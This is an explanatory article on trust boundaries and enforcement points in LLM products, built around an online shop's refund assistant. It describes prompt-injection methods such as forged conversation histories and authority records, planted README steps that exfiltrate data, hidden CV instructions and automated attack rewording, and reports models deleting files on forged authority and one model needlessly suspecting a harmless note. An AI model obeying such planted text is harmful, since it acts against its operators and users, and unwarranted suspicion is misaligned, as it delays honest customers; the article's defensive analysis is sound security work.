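# Trust boundaries in products built on large language models: what to treat as untrusted, where to enforce policy, and why the model cannot guarantee it

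## What an LLM product is made of, and what a trust boundary is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Companies build products such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and email sorters by surrounding an LLM with ordinary software, which gathers the text to send to the model and acts on its output. Several organisations usually run parts of that software, and some of the text comes from strangers. The product's designers therefore have to decide which parts to rely on, for what, and where to put checks that catch failures.

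An online shop might have an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The shop is the operator, the organisation that builds and runs the product. A customer types into the client, the app or web page that sends requests to the operator's server. For each request, the server identifies the customer and assembles the text for the model. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the request. Many operators pass all their model traffic through a gateway, a proxy run by or for them that holds their keys to providers' services. Some use a router, a third-party service that forwards each request to one of many providers. Safeguards are the filters, classifiers, guard models and approval steps that operators and providers add to catch harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Tools are functions that let the assistant look things up or change something, for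 example in the order database or the payment system.

### One sequence of tokens

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers usually send a chat to a model as a list of messages, each labelled with its author's role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, explains that software first flattens this list into a single sequence, with control tokens marking where each turn begins or ends. The model receives only this sequence and continues it. If the developer leaves off the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

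OpenAI (2025) published the full format for its gpt-oss models, using a weather question as an example. The example starts with a system message containing dates and settings, followed by a developer message containing the operator's instructions and the list of tools, and then the user's question. The model then adds its working notes and a request for the weather in San Francisco, which are followed by the weather service's reply and a marker that opens the next turn. Together, these make up the context. The operator's instructions, which the user normally never sees, are usually called the system prompt, though OpenAI's format puts them in the developer message. The shop's context might also include a refund policy, an order history and an email that the customer pasted in.

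Written as mathematics, the model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence is the model's only input, so instructions have no separate channel, and the role markers are tokens in the same sequence. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

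Developers train models to give the markers weight. In OpenAI's format, the system role outranks the developer role, which outranks the user role, and tool results come last. A model that has learned this ranking well will follow the shop's instructions over a conflicting line in a retrieved document, but no separate piece of code enforces the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for output formats. An operator can ask for a particular data format in the prompt, but the request only influences the model. To guarantee the format, the operator has to enforce a grammar during sampling, which means ruling out any next token that would break the format. Even then, the guarantee covers only the shape of the output, so a correctly formatted refund request can still name the wrong customer.

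### The tool-call loop

A model that only produces text can't refund anybody. It can, however, produce text that other software treats as a request. This is a tool call: structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide lists refunds for lost orders among its examples, and for the shop the steps would run like this:

1. The operator's server sends the context to the model along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes.
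2. The model outputs a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount.
3. The operator's code reads the call and runs the refund, or declines to.
4. The code adds the result to the context and sends the whole sequence back.
5. The model produces either another call or a final answer for the customer.

An agent is a model run in this loop, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software always sits between the model's proposal and the refund. Security engineers call this an enforcement point, meaning software outside the model that can refuse an action whatever the model outputs.

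For most tools, the operator runs that software. For a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and may repeat the loop several times before the operator's code receives anything. The operator chose to switch the tool on but cannot stop an individual search.

The loop also adds tool descriptions to the context at the start (OpenAI inserts them into the system message) and the result of every tool call afterwards. If a tool fetches a web page, the text its author wrote is then in the same sequence as the shop's refund policy, and the model's next proposal depends on both.

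### Boundaries and the word "untrusted"

To find weaknesses in a design, engineers often start by drawing its parts and the data that flows between them, then mark where the level of trust changes. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two running programs. Calls across a trust boundary often need a check of who is calling and what they may do, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* also lists connections to third-party services as an example. In an LLM product, these would include connections to the router, the provider and many of the tools.

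The term isn't entirely settled. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog traces a close relative, "privilege boundaries", to a 2004 book by Swiderski and Snyder, and discusses what would be lost by dropping the word "trust". That is a fair question, since the word encourages people to think about character. A more mechanical definition avoids this problem: a trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parts that different parties control or can influence, so that what crosses needs checking. The words "can influence" are important in an LLM product. For example, the shop owns its database of product reviews and keeps it on its own password-protected machines, but strangers wrote the reviews.

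An untrusted component is one whose misbehaviour must not break a stated security property. Suppose the property is that no customer can obtain a refund on someone else's order. The customer's browser is untrusted, so the server checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account and ignores any ownership data from the browser. The model is untrusted too, so the server must make the same check after the model proposes a refund. A bad proposal could result from an attack, a bug or chance. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* points out that random sampling alone produces some errors, and recommends a trust boundary between a model's responses and any software that processes them.

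A component is trusted or untrusted with respect to a particular property. The same shop can sensibly rely on the model to keep its replies polite, because a rude reply calls for an apology but doesn't break any security property.

### What computer security had already worked out

These ideas predate language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried about users with legitimate accounts and bad intentions, who can't be stopped by keeping outsiders off the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted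 operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions can't be relied on. It must always be invoked, because any programs that can skip the check become part of the security machinery, and someone has to vet them just as strictly. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it meets the first two requirements.

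The HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the time, failed the test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. Anderson argued that if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and people who had tried to break in had succeeded. A language model does worse by the same standard, because nobody can test its behaviour completely and anyone who contributes text to the context has a way to change that behaviour.

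Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An assistant that only reports delivery dates doesn't need a refund tool, and without one, no failure of the model can issue a refund.

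Two of the other principles apply directly to enforcement points. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, which is close to Anderson's second requirement. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access by default and listing what to permit. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions usually stops a legitimate user from working, and that user complains. An error in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings that a design deserves a second look, not as absolute rules, because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws.

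### The confused deputy

An incident involving a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) shows a gap in least privilege. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

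Hardy explained why the obvious fix, having the compiler check the file name, doesn't work. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories. The name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. Someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. And the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, so the programmers would have had to revise the compiler whenever another appeared.

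Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence its installers had granted, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove a right of access. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, the installers give it another for the statistics file, and each ticket both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user without the right to write to the billing file has no ticket for it to give the compiler, so the mistake can't occur.

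A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The shop's assistant is a natural candidate because it can pay refunds on the shop's behalf and takes requests from the public. It is also in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler had separate code for writing statistics and for writing debugging output, so it kept the two purposes distinct and lacked only a way to declare them. A language model receives the shop's instructions and a stranger's in one sequence, and both shape the same output.

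### Prompt injection, and why it differs from SQL injection

Prompt injection is text from an unauthorised source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The attacker can type the text into the product (direct injection) or plant it in something the product will later process, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection), which requires no access to the product. Willison coined the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, and complains that many people now use it for any trick that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing.

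*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives a mild example. A recruiter's software asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that instruction, the hidden text determines the result, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as material to be assessed.

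The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types SQL, the database executes it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program supplies the command with an empty slot and passes the visitor's input separately, as a value for that slot. The database treats the input only as a value, whatever characters it contains. Because this keeps code and data separate by construction, no one has to guess which inputs look dangerous.

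A language model has no such slot. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, mark the data as data, or scan for injection attempts, but he regards all of these as efforts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. NCC Group, a security firm that tests such systems for clients, takes the same view in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, calling an instruction to a model "much more a suggestion".

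This argument shows that LLMs lack the guarantee a parameterised query gives. It doesn't show that training can't make injection rare, and David C says only that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. How rare training has made it has to be measured. But even a low rate is not a guarantee, particularly when the attacker can keep rewording and trying again.

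For that reason he would rather class the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" than treat prompt injection as another kind of code injection. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy's capabilities would have fixed the compiler, but with a model they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage. He says designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

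## Mapping the components: who controls each one and what it may be relied on for

The online shop's support assistant can read support tickets, look up orders, send email and issue refunds. It may refund up to €50 on its own, and staff must approve anything larger. The shop runs a gateway that passes its model traffic to a router, which picks a provider. One of the assistant's tools, parcel tracking, belongs to another company.

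### One refund, hop by hop

A customer's €38 kettle has arrived broken, and she wants her money back.

1. Her app sends the shop's server her message, the ticket number and a session token, a random string that the server issued when she logged in.
2. The server uses the token to find her account and confirms that the ticket belongs to it. It builds the context from the system prompt, the ticket's earlier messages, her new message and the tool descriptions.
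3. The server sends the context to the gateway, which adds the key that the router's company issued to the shop and records the cost.
4. The router forwards the request to a provider, whose model proposes an order lookup. The proposal travels back through the router and the gateway to the server.
5. The server runs the lookup for her account only, adds the result to the context and sends everything round again. This time the model asks for the parcel's status, so the server gives the tracking number to the parcel company and adds the reply.
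6. In the third round the model proposes a €38 refund. The server hands this to the refund service, a separate program that checks who owns the order, what they paid, any earlier refunds and the €50 limit. Then it pays.
7. Two more rounds produce a confirmation email and a closing message on the ticket.

Handling the kettle ticket sends the context out five times. Each time, the router's company receives the customer's ticket in readable form, and four of the five replies contain a tool call that the company could change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why encryption doesn't prevent this. TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects one connection at a time. A router ends the incoming connection and opens another to the provider, so it holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in plaintext. The software that receives the reply has no way to check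 whether it is the provider's original or a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study that found malicious routers able to alter tool calls or steal secrets.

### The component table

| Component | Who controls it | What it sees in plaintext | What it can alter | What the shop relies on it for | Rule it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
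| Client | Whoever holds the device | The customer's own messages, orders and session token | Anything it sends | Display and early error messages | None |
| Server | The shop | All tickets and model traffic | The context, tool calls and replies | Identifying the customer, keeping the history, assembling the context | A session reaches only its own account's tickets and orders |
| Order database | The shop, though customers write some of the text | Orders, prices, addresses, refund status | The facts that other checks use | Correct owners and amounts | Only named programs may connect |
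| Gateway | The shop | All model traffic | All model traffic | Holding the router's key, counting costs | Only the server may send requests, up to a spending limit |
| Router | Another company | All model traffic | All model traffic, including tool calls | Delivering requests | None that protects the shop |
| Provider | Another company | Every context and reply | Every reply | Running the model, handling data as agreed | Its own usage limits |
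| Model | The provider trains it; anyone whose text enters the context can influence it | The whole context | Its replies and proposed tool calls | Useful drafts and proposals | None |
| Message filter | The shop | Messages to and from the model | Whether a message goes through | Catching some bad messages | None that must always hold |
| Refund service | The shop | Account, order, amount, approval | Payments | Applying the refund rules | Own orders only, no more than the unrefunded price, staff approval above €50 |
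| Staff approver | The shop's employee | The ticket and order | The decision on a large refund | Judgement about unusual cases | Approves or refuses refunds above €50 |
| Email service | The shop | Outgoing messages | Outgoing messages | Delivery | Mail goes only to the address on the account |
| Parcel tracking | The parcel company | The tracking number | The status and any text sent with it | A delivery status, which may be wrong | None |

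The refund service enforces the €50 limit, whatever amount the model proposes. The shop may also state the limit in the system prompt so that the assistant doesn't promise a customer €200. If a customer gets the model to ignore that instruction, the assistant may promise too much, but the service still won't refund more than €50.

Contracts limit what the outside companies do with the text they see. OpenRouter, which runs a router, states that it doesn't store prompts or responses unless the customer opts in or it flags the content as possible child sexual abuse material. The plaintext still passes through its machines. Hardware can protect the text further with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's operator. DuckDuckGo offers two chat models that run in such an environment on servers operated by Tinfoil, and says that Tinfoil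 therefore can't see the prompts or replies. Unless a provider offers something similar, the map should show that it can read all the text it handles.

### Relied on for what, and against whom

Security engineers usually sort security properties into confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (it keeps working). The shop can reasonably depend on the router for availability, because an outage is obvious and the shop can switch to another route. For confidentiality, it has only the company's promise. It has no assurance of the integrity of tool calls, so the refund service repeats every check that matters.

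The answer also depends on the adversary. A hostile user has an account and full control of a client. The server's session check keeps him out of other people's tickets, and the refund service keeps him from claiming refunds on their orders. He can still send thousands of messages and run up the shop's bill. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends enforced spending limits, since alerts alone don't stop traffic, but warns that enforcement can block legitimate requests. If all users share one limit, the hostile user can exhaust it and take the assistant offline, so the server also needs a limit per account.

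Someone with no account who never contacts the assistant can still write text that reaches it, such as a product review that the shop's own software delivers. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites and found that 15 collected text from the site without separating the owner's words from visitors' words. Seven plugins then put the collected text into the context as system messages, the role with the most authority. The researchers also randomly sampled 100 online shops using the most popular plugin and found that 13 of the chatbots could recount details from customer reviews.

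A session check doesn't help against this adversary, because the session belongs to the customer. The rule on email addresses stops the assistant from mailing her order history to a stranger, but a planted instruction could still put a fraudulent link in a genuine email from the shop.

An intermediary such as the router can read and rewrite everything in transit without having to manipulate the model. It can't obtain a refund on an order outside the customer's account, but it could forge a €38 refund that she never requested, since a forged call within the rules looks like any other. An insider may be able to change the rules or the facts behind them. If an employee edits an order's price in the database, the refund service will work as designed but pay out the wrong amount. The refund service's row in the table therefore depends on the order database's row, and the shop should restrict and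 log changes to both the service and the database.

### The client

The shop wrote the app, but it runs on somebody else's device. The device's owner can read what the app sends, change it, or send requests from another program. A limit that exists only on the app's screen can therefore be bypassed.

Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (*LM-Scout*, 2025) examined 181 Android apps with language-model features from the position of a user who can inspect and modify the app and its traffic. They got past at least one restriction in 127. Of the 68 apps that limited message length, 63 enforced the limit only in the text box. The other five checked it on the server, and the researchers couldn't get past those checks. Payment limits failed in 95 of 115 apps, in some cases because the app itself counted the free queries. Six apps showed part of an answer and charged for the rest, although their servers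 had already sent the full text to the phone.

Checks in the client are still useful. The shop's app can grey out the refund button on an order that is too old, which saves an honest customer some time, but the refund service has to check the date again.

#### Provider keys

Anyone who holds a provider key can use the model at the operator's expense. OpenAI tells developers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app and to route requests through their own server, but many don't. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic that 444 iPhone apps sent from test phones and found usable access to a model in 282 of them.

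Fifty-four of these apps sent the provider key itself. In 28 of those, the same request contained the system prompt, because the provider's interface expects the key and the messages together. Another 92 had moved the key to a server, but the server answered any request without requiring a login. Moving the key is therefore only part of the fix. The server also has to authenticate requests, which is harder to add afterwards. Ninety days after the researchers notified the developers, 12 of the open servers had added authentication and 31 still answered everyone.

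The remaining 136 apps used access tokens that the researchers could reuse with their own prompts. These are the least clear-cut cases in the count, because users can always find the token for their own session, and the damage depends on what the server allows a token to do and for how long. Still, 30 of these apps accepted the same token three months later. Most of the 282 apps were small, with a median of 16 user ratings, though one had about 2.3 million.

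A key that was safe to publish can also become a secret later. Google had long told developers that they could safely include API keys for services such as Maps in web pages. Then it launched its language-model service, Gemini, and if someone enabled Gemini in an existing project, the project's old keys could start working for Gemini too. Leon found 2,863 such keys on public web pages, including Google's own (*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*). Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) quotes a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft. Google responded with a new type of key for Gemini and set September 2026 as the date for refusing the old type.

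Some features, such as live voice, work better if the client connects directly to the provider. For these, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a short-lived secret. The operator's server requests it for the client and can tie it to one user's identifier. The long-lived key stays on the server.

#### Conversation history and roles

A model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so some other software has to supply the earlier messages each time. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) writes turn $t$ of a conversation as

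$$C(t) = A(H(t), P(t)), \qquad r(t) = M(C(t))$$

where $H$ is the stored history, $P$ is the current prompt, $A$ is the step that assembles them into the context $C$, and the model $M$ turns $C$ into the reply $r$. The model receives only $C$. If the client supplies $H$, a user can insert a message in which the assistant already agreed to a refund, and the model has no record to compare it with.

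Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. About 8,000 websites used these eight plugins, seven of which accepted forged system messages as well as forged assistant messages. Training a model to rank system messages above user messages does not protect it when a visitor can label their own text as a system message. In the researchers' experiments, forged histories made attackers three to eight times as successful at getting a chatbot to do things outside its job, such as writing code. The plugins' administration pages did not show site owners that messages had been forged. After the researchers reported the flaw, the developers of the most widely used plugin fixed it.

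The shop's server should accept only the new message and the ticket number from the client. It loads the earlier messages from its own database, labels the new text as the user's and adds the system prompt itself. If the history has to stay in the browser, the server can sign it with a secret key and reject any history whose signature doesn't match. The signature should also cover the ticket and turn numbers, and the server has to store the latest turn number. Otherwise a user could send back an older history with a valid signature, from before the assistant refused the refund.

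### Two published threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts the designer assumes will work. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) place one trust boundary between an agent and its tools, with a checking proxy on it. The model, its prompt, the text that tools return and the arguments the agent writes are all on the untrusted side. They assume the agent might propose any call it can express, whatever the cause.

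The design relies on five assumptions about what can be trusted. The platform attaches the agent's identity to every call, in a place the agent cannot write to. The proxy uses that identity to choose the right policy. A connector translates the call into the operations, records and fields that the policy refers to. The data's owner writes a policy that sets the right limits. The backend, such as the shop's order database or payment system, carries out the call as translated. The threat model excludes a compromised platform or proxy, malicious policy authors, supply-chain attacks and any path that bypasses the proxy.

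For the shop, the line between the agent and its tools addresses only part of the router problem. If the router rewrites a tool call, the proxy can check it like any other bad proposed call. But the router also reads every ticket on its way to the model, and that traffic never crosses the line.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers and identifies what designers take for granted at each:

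- **Foundation:** the trained model is sound.
- **Cognitive:** its chain of reasoning is correct.
- **Memory:** retrieved text is reliable.
- **Tool execution:** tool results are true.
- **Coordination:** other agents' messages deserve the trust their role suggests.
- **Ecosystem:** installed tools, packages and models are harmless.
- **Governance:** logs faithfully reflect what the agent intended.

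Chu then lists six kinds of actor who might break these assumptions: the developer, the operator, the user, another agent, a supplier, and the environment, which includes web pages and tool results. Chu considers a defence unsound if it assumes all six are honest. The survey also sorts attackers by their position, knowledge and persistence, and by whether they target confidentiality, integrity or availability.

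Chu offers a proof that a control confined to one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which give each layer a separate attack surface and let each control read only one of those surfaces. Real attacks often cross layers. A malicious review is stored as a document, returned as a search result, and then added to the context as tokens, and a check at any of those points might catch it. The list of assumptions is more useful to a designer than the theorem.

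The two models work well together. The line Millstone and colleagues draw gives the shop a short list of the parts its refund rule depends on. Chu's actors help the shop identify ways those parts could fail, such as a poisoned software package in the refund service or an employee who raises the limit. Millstone and colleagues exclude both cases, which is reasonable for a paper about one mechanism, but the shop has to account for them.

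### Drawing the map for another product

1. **Write each security property as a sentence that could turn out false.** "Refunds are secure" gives nobody anything to test. "No customer receives money for another customer's order" does.

2. **Follow a real request for every tool.** Network logs are better than the architecture diagram here, because the diagram may predate the router. Include the return journey and every company that handles the data.

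3. **Mark who can read and who can change the data at each hop.** Encryption protects a connection only between its two ends, so write down where each connection ends.

4. **Trace all the text in the context back to the people who could have written it.** NCC Group advises giving a model no more trust than the author of its least trusted source. A model that reads the system prompt, a customer's message and public reviews gets the trust due to a reviewer. The same applies downstream: if its summary goes into the ticket history, any model that later reads the ticket inherits the reviewer's level of trust.

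5. **For each property, assume that each component in turn does the worst thing it can.** Look for the software that would still refuse the action. Include the model and any guard models in this exercise. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, places models in a threat model as assets, controls and threat actors, so a model that serves as a safeguard still belongs on the list of possible attackers.

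6. **Where nothing would refuse, change the design or record the risk.** The operator can add an enforcement point, take away the tool, keep the data out of the context, or accept the risk with somebody's name beside it.

7. **List the parts that each property still depends on, and redraw the map when anything changes.** A new tool or provider is an obvious reason. Leon's Google keys are a less obvious one, since they became dangerous when someone switched on a service elsewhere in the same project.

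At step 5, the shop's refund property holds because the refund service would refuse a claim on another customer's order, whether the client, the model, the router or the parcel company caused it. The property "only the shop and the customer can read a ticket" fails because the router and the provider both receive the text, and no check on a tool call can undo that disclosure.

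## Deciding how far to rely on the model

The shop's component table lists no rule that the model enforces. If the shop wrote "never refund more than €50" in the system prompt, a current model would comply in nearly every conversation. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an exception would do and whether someone could cause one on purpose.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

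Developers mainly handle conflicting instructions by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources such as OpenAI's ranking of message roles. They create training conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one. For example, the system message might cap refunds at €50 while a retrieved web page contains an instruction to refund €500. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make replies that respect the cap more probable.

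Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $x$ for the whole context and $y$ for an output such as a call for a €500 refund. Before and after training, the model computes the same kind of quantity:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$, but it doesn't divide the input $x$ into one channel for instructions and another for data, so the tokens of a web page in $x$ still affect the probability of the output $y$.

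For the cap to work as a rule, the probability that the model breaks it would have to be negligible in every context anyone can create. Training lowers that probability on the developer's examples and usually on similar contexts, but nobody can check all the others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible messages of 100 tokens. An operator can remove the randomness by having the software always pick the most probable token, so that the same context should always produce the same output, but an attacker can still send a different context.

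Better training also can't supply evidence that the context lacks. As Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a model can't verify a claim of authority in a stored record from the record itself. Suppose the shop's ticket history contains a note that the finance department has raised the refund limit. The words are the same whether finance or a customer wrote them. The shop's server can tell the difference because it has a record of which account was logged in when the note arrived.

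Leong gave three OpenAI models a system prompt that allowed them only to read files, then had the user ask for a deletion. With nothing else in the context, none of the models attempted it. When a stored record claimed that their permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none. The newer models did much better, but none of the three had any evidence about whether the claim was true.

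### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model follows a planted instruction once in every thousand attempts. If $p$ is the chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

For small $p$ this is close to $1 - e^{-np}$, so only the product $np$ matters. Making the model ten times more resistant cuts the chance over 1,000 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts raises it back to 63%. A script can send that many messages. Someone who plants an instruction in a product review doesn't need a script, because every customer who asks about the product triggers another attempt.

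Real attempts are not independent, since the chance that one succeeds depends on what happened in earlier ones. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-4o-mini received 50 different forged records, ten times each, and obeyed in 10 of the 500 trials, or 2%. All ten came from a single record, which worked every time, while the other 49 never worked. The 2% average therefore doesn't describe an attacker's chances. Resending one of the 49 would have failed every time, but an attacker who tried all 50 would have found the one that worked and could then have kept using it.

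In published tests, success rates for repeated attacks also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula gives near certainty. The rates probably rise more slowly because some targets are much easier than others, so attackers break the easy ones early and spend their later attempts on the hard ones.

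The formula also leaves out what people do between attempts. The shop can limit $n$ by suspending an account after a run of suspicious messages, and the attacker can raise $p$ by studying the refusals and rewording the request.

### Attackers who adapt

Rewording an attack can greatly change how often it works. In Leong's main experiments, which use a harmless stand-in for an attack, an agent manages files. One stored note tells it to preserve a directory, and a forged note tells it to delete files. Two versions of the forged note never worked on GPT-5.5, so a developer who tested only those would have called the model immune. Four other versions, tested in the same session and aimed at the same deletion, worked in 81% to 100% of trials.

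Leong then automated the rewording. A second language model generated variants of the note without seeing the defence, which was the strongest protective prompt Leong had tried on GPT-4.1-mini. Within 50 queries it produced a variant that worked every time. A different rewriting model needed 62 queries to find a promising variant, which then worked on all 120 new tasks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 900 queries over 20 rounds of rewriting produced no variant that worked. GPT-4.1-mini is an old model, and the attack on it no longer worked when Leong retested it later, so the result is little evidence about current models, but it does show that an attacker can find a weakness with few queries where one exists.

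*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025, applied the same idea to defences from the research literature. They tuned their attacks to each of 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence's score against attacks that predate it is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform once attackers have studied it.

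A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Leong found that GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials on one server configuration and in 1 of 126 on another, with the same model name, system prompt and type of attack. An operator who tests a protective prompt in July therefore can't assume that it will work as well in August, even under the same model name. The shop's refund service doesn't have this problem, because the shop decides when its code changes.

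### When a model doubts a request

Leong's study drew attention in August 2026 for suggesting that a model can recognise a forgery and still act on it, but Leong withdrew that interpretation in October. In the study's first version, GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect the forged authority in 98.7% of trials and to delete the files in 99.3%. The software had searched for keywords to detect doubt, so it counted phrases such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as doubt.

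For the corrected version, Leong ran a new experiment on ten models and kept every response. The models received a forged record and an instruction, in one of two wordings, to analyse their context before acting. In 509 of the 3,000 responses, the model deleted the files. Two other language models, used as judges, agreed that 25 of those 509 responses also treated the record's claim as forged or impossible to verify. Those 25 included only 12 distinct texts, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-nano. So a model can express doubt about the record and still delete the files, but this is rare.

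Seven of the ten models never deleted anything when the prompt included an added paragraph instructing them to analyse. Two of the seven, both Claude models, hadn't deleted anything without it either. The other five had, in between 15 and 150 of 150 trials, so adding the paragraph stopped their deletions.

But the effect depended heavily on the wording. Under the shorter version, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 responses and deleted the files in 6. Under the longer version, which ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it never expressed doubt and deleted the files in all 150. If the shop added "check that the request is genuine" to its system prompt, it could get strong protection or none, and it would have to test that exact text on that exact model to find out which.

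Suspicion was sometimes misplaced, too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never deleted the files, but it expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. A support assistant that did the same would delay honest customers.

### Documents that the agent is supposed to follow

The instruction hierarchy works best when a document has no legitimate reason to contain instructions. A shop's assistant shouldn't take instructions from a product review. But a developer who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the README, the file of setup instructions that comes with most software projects.

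*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent follows a step that an attacker has added to a project's README file. The attacker can publish or edit the project's documentation but has no access to the victim's computer. The agent can run commands, read files and connect to the internet on that computer, and the added step has it send out a file of private data. On a benchmark of 500 real README files, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time against a commercially deployed agent. That is the highest rate across the test conditions, though the results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. In simulation, models from four families also followed the planted instructions.

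People did no better. None of the 15 participants in the researchers' user study detected the planted instructions.

Ranking sources doesn't help much, because the genuine steps and the malicious one come from the same file and so have the same rank. The agent would have to judge what each step does and whether the user would want it. The shop would face the same difficulty if it told its assistant to follow manufacturers' returns guides, since these legitimately contain instructions that the shop didn't write.

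### What developers report about their models

Developers publish safety test results in the system card that accompanies a model's release, often with separate results for direct and indirect injection. The shop's assistant reads tickets all day, and *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), a study of 14 models, lists tickets among the material that can carry an indirect attack, along with documents, web pages and tool results.

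VentureBeat and The Decoder break down results for Anthropic's models by setting. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figures OpenAI reported in October 2026.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
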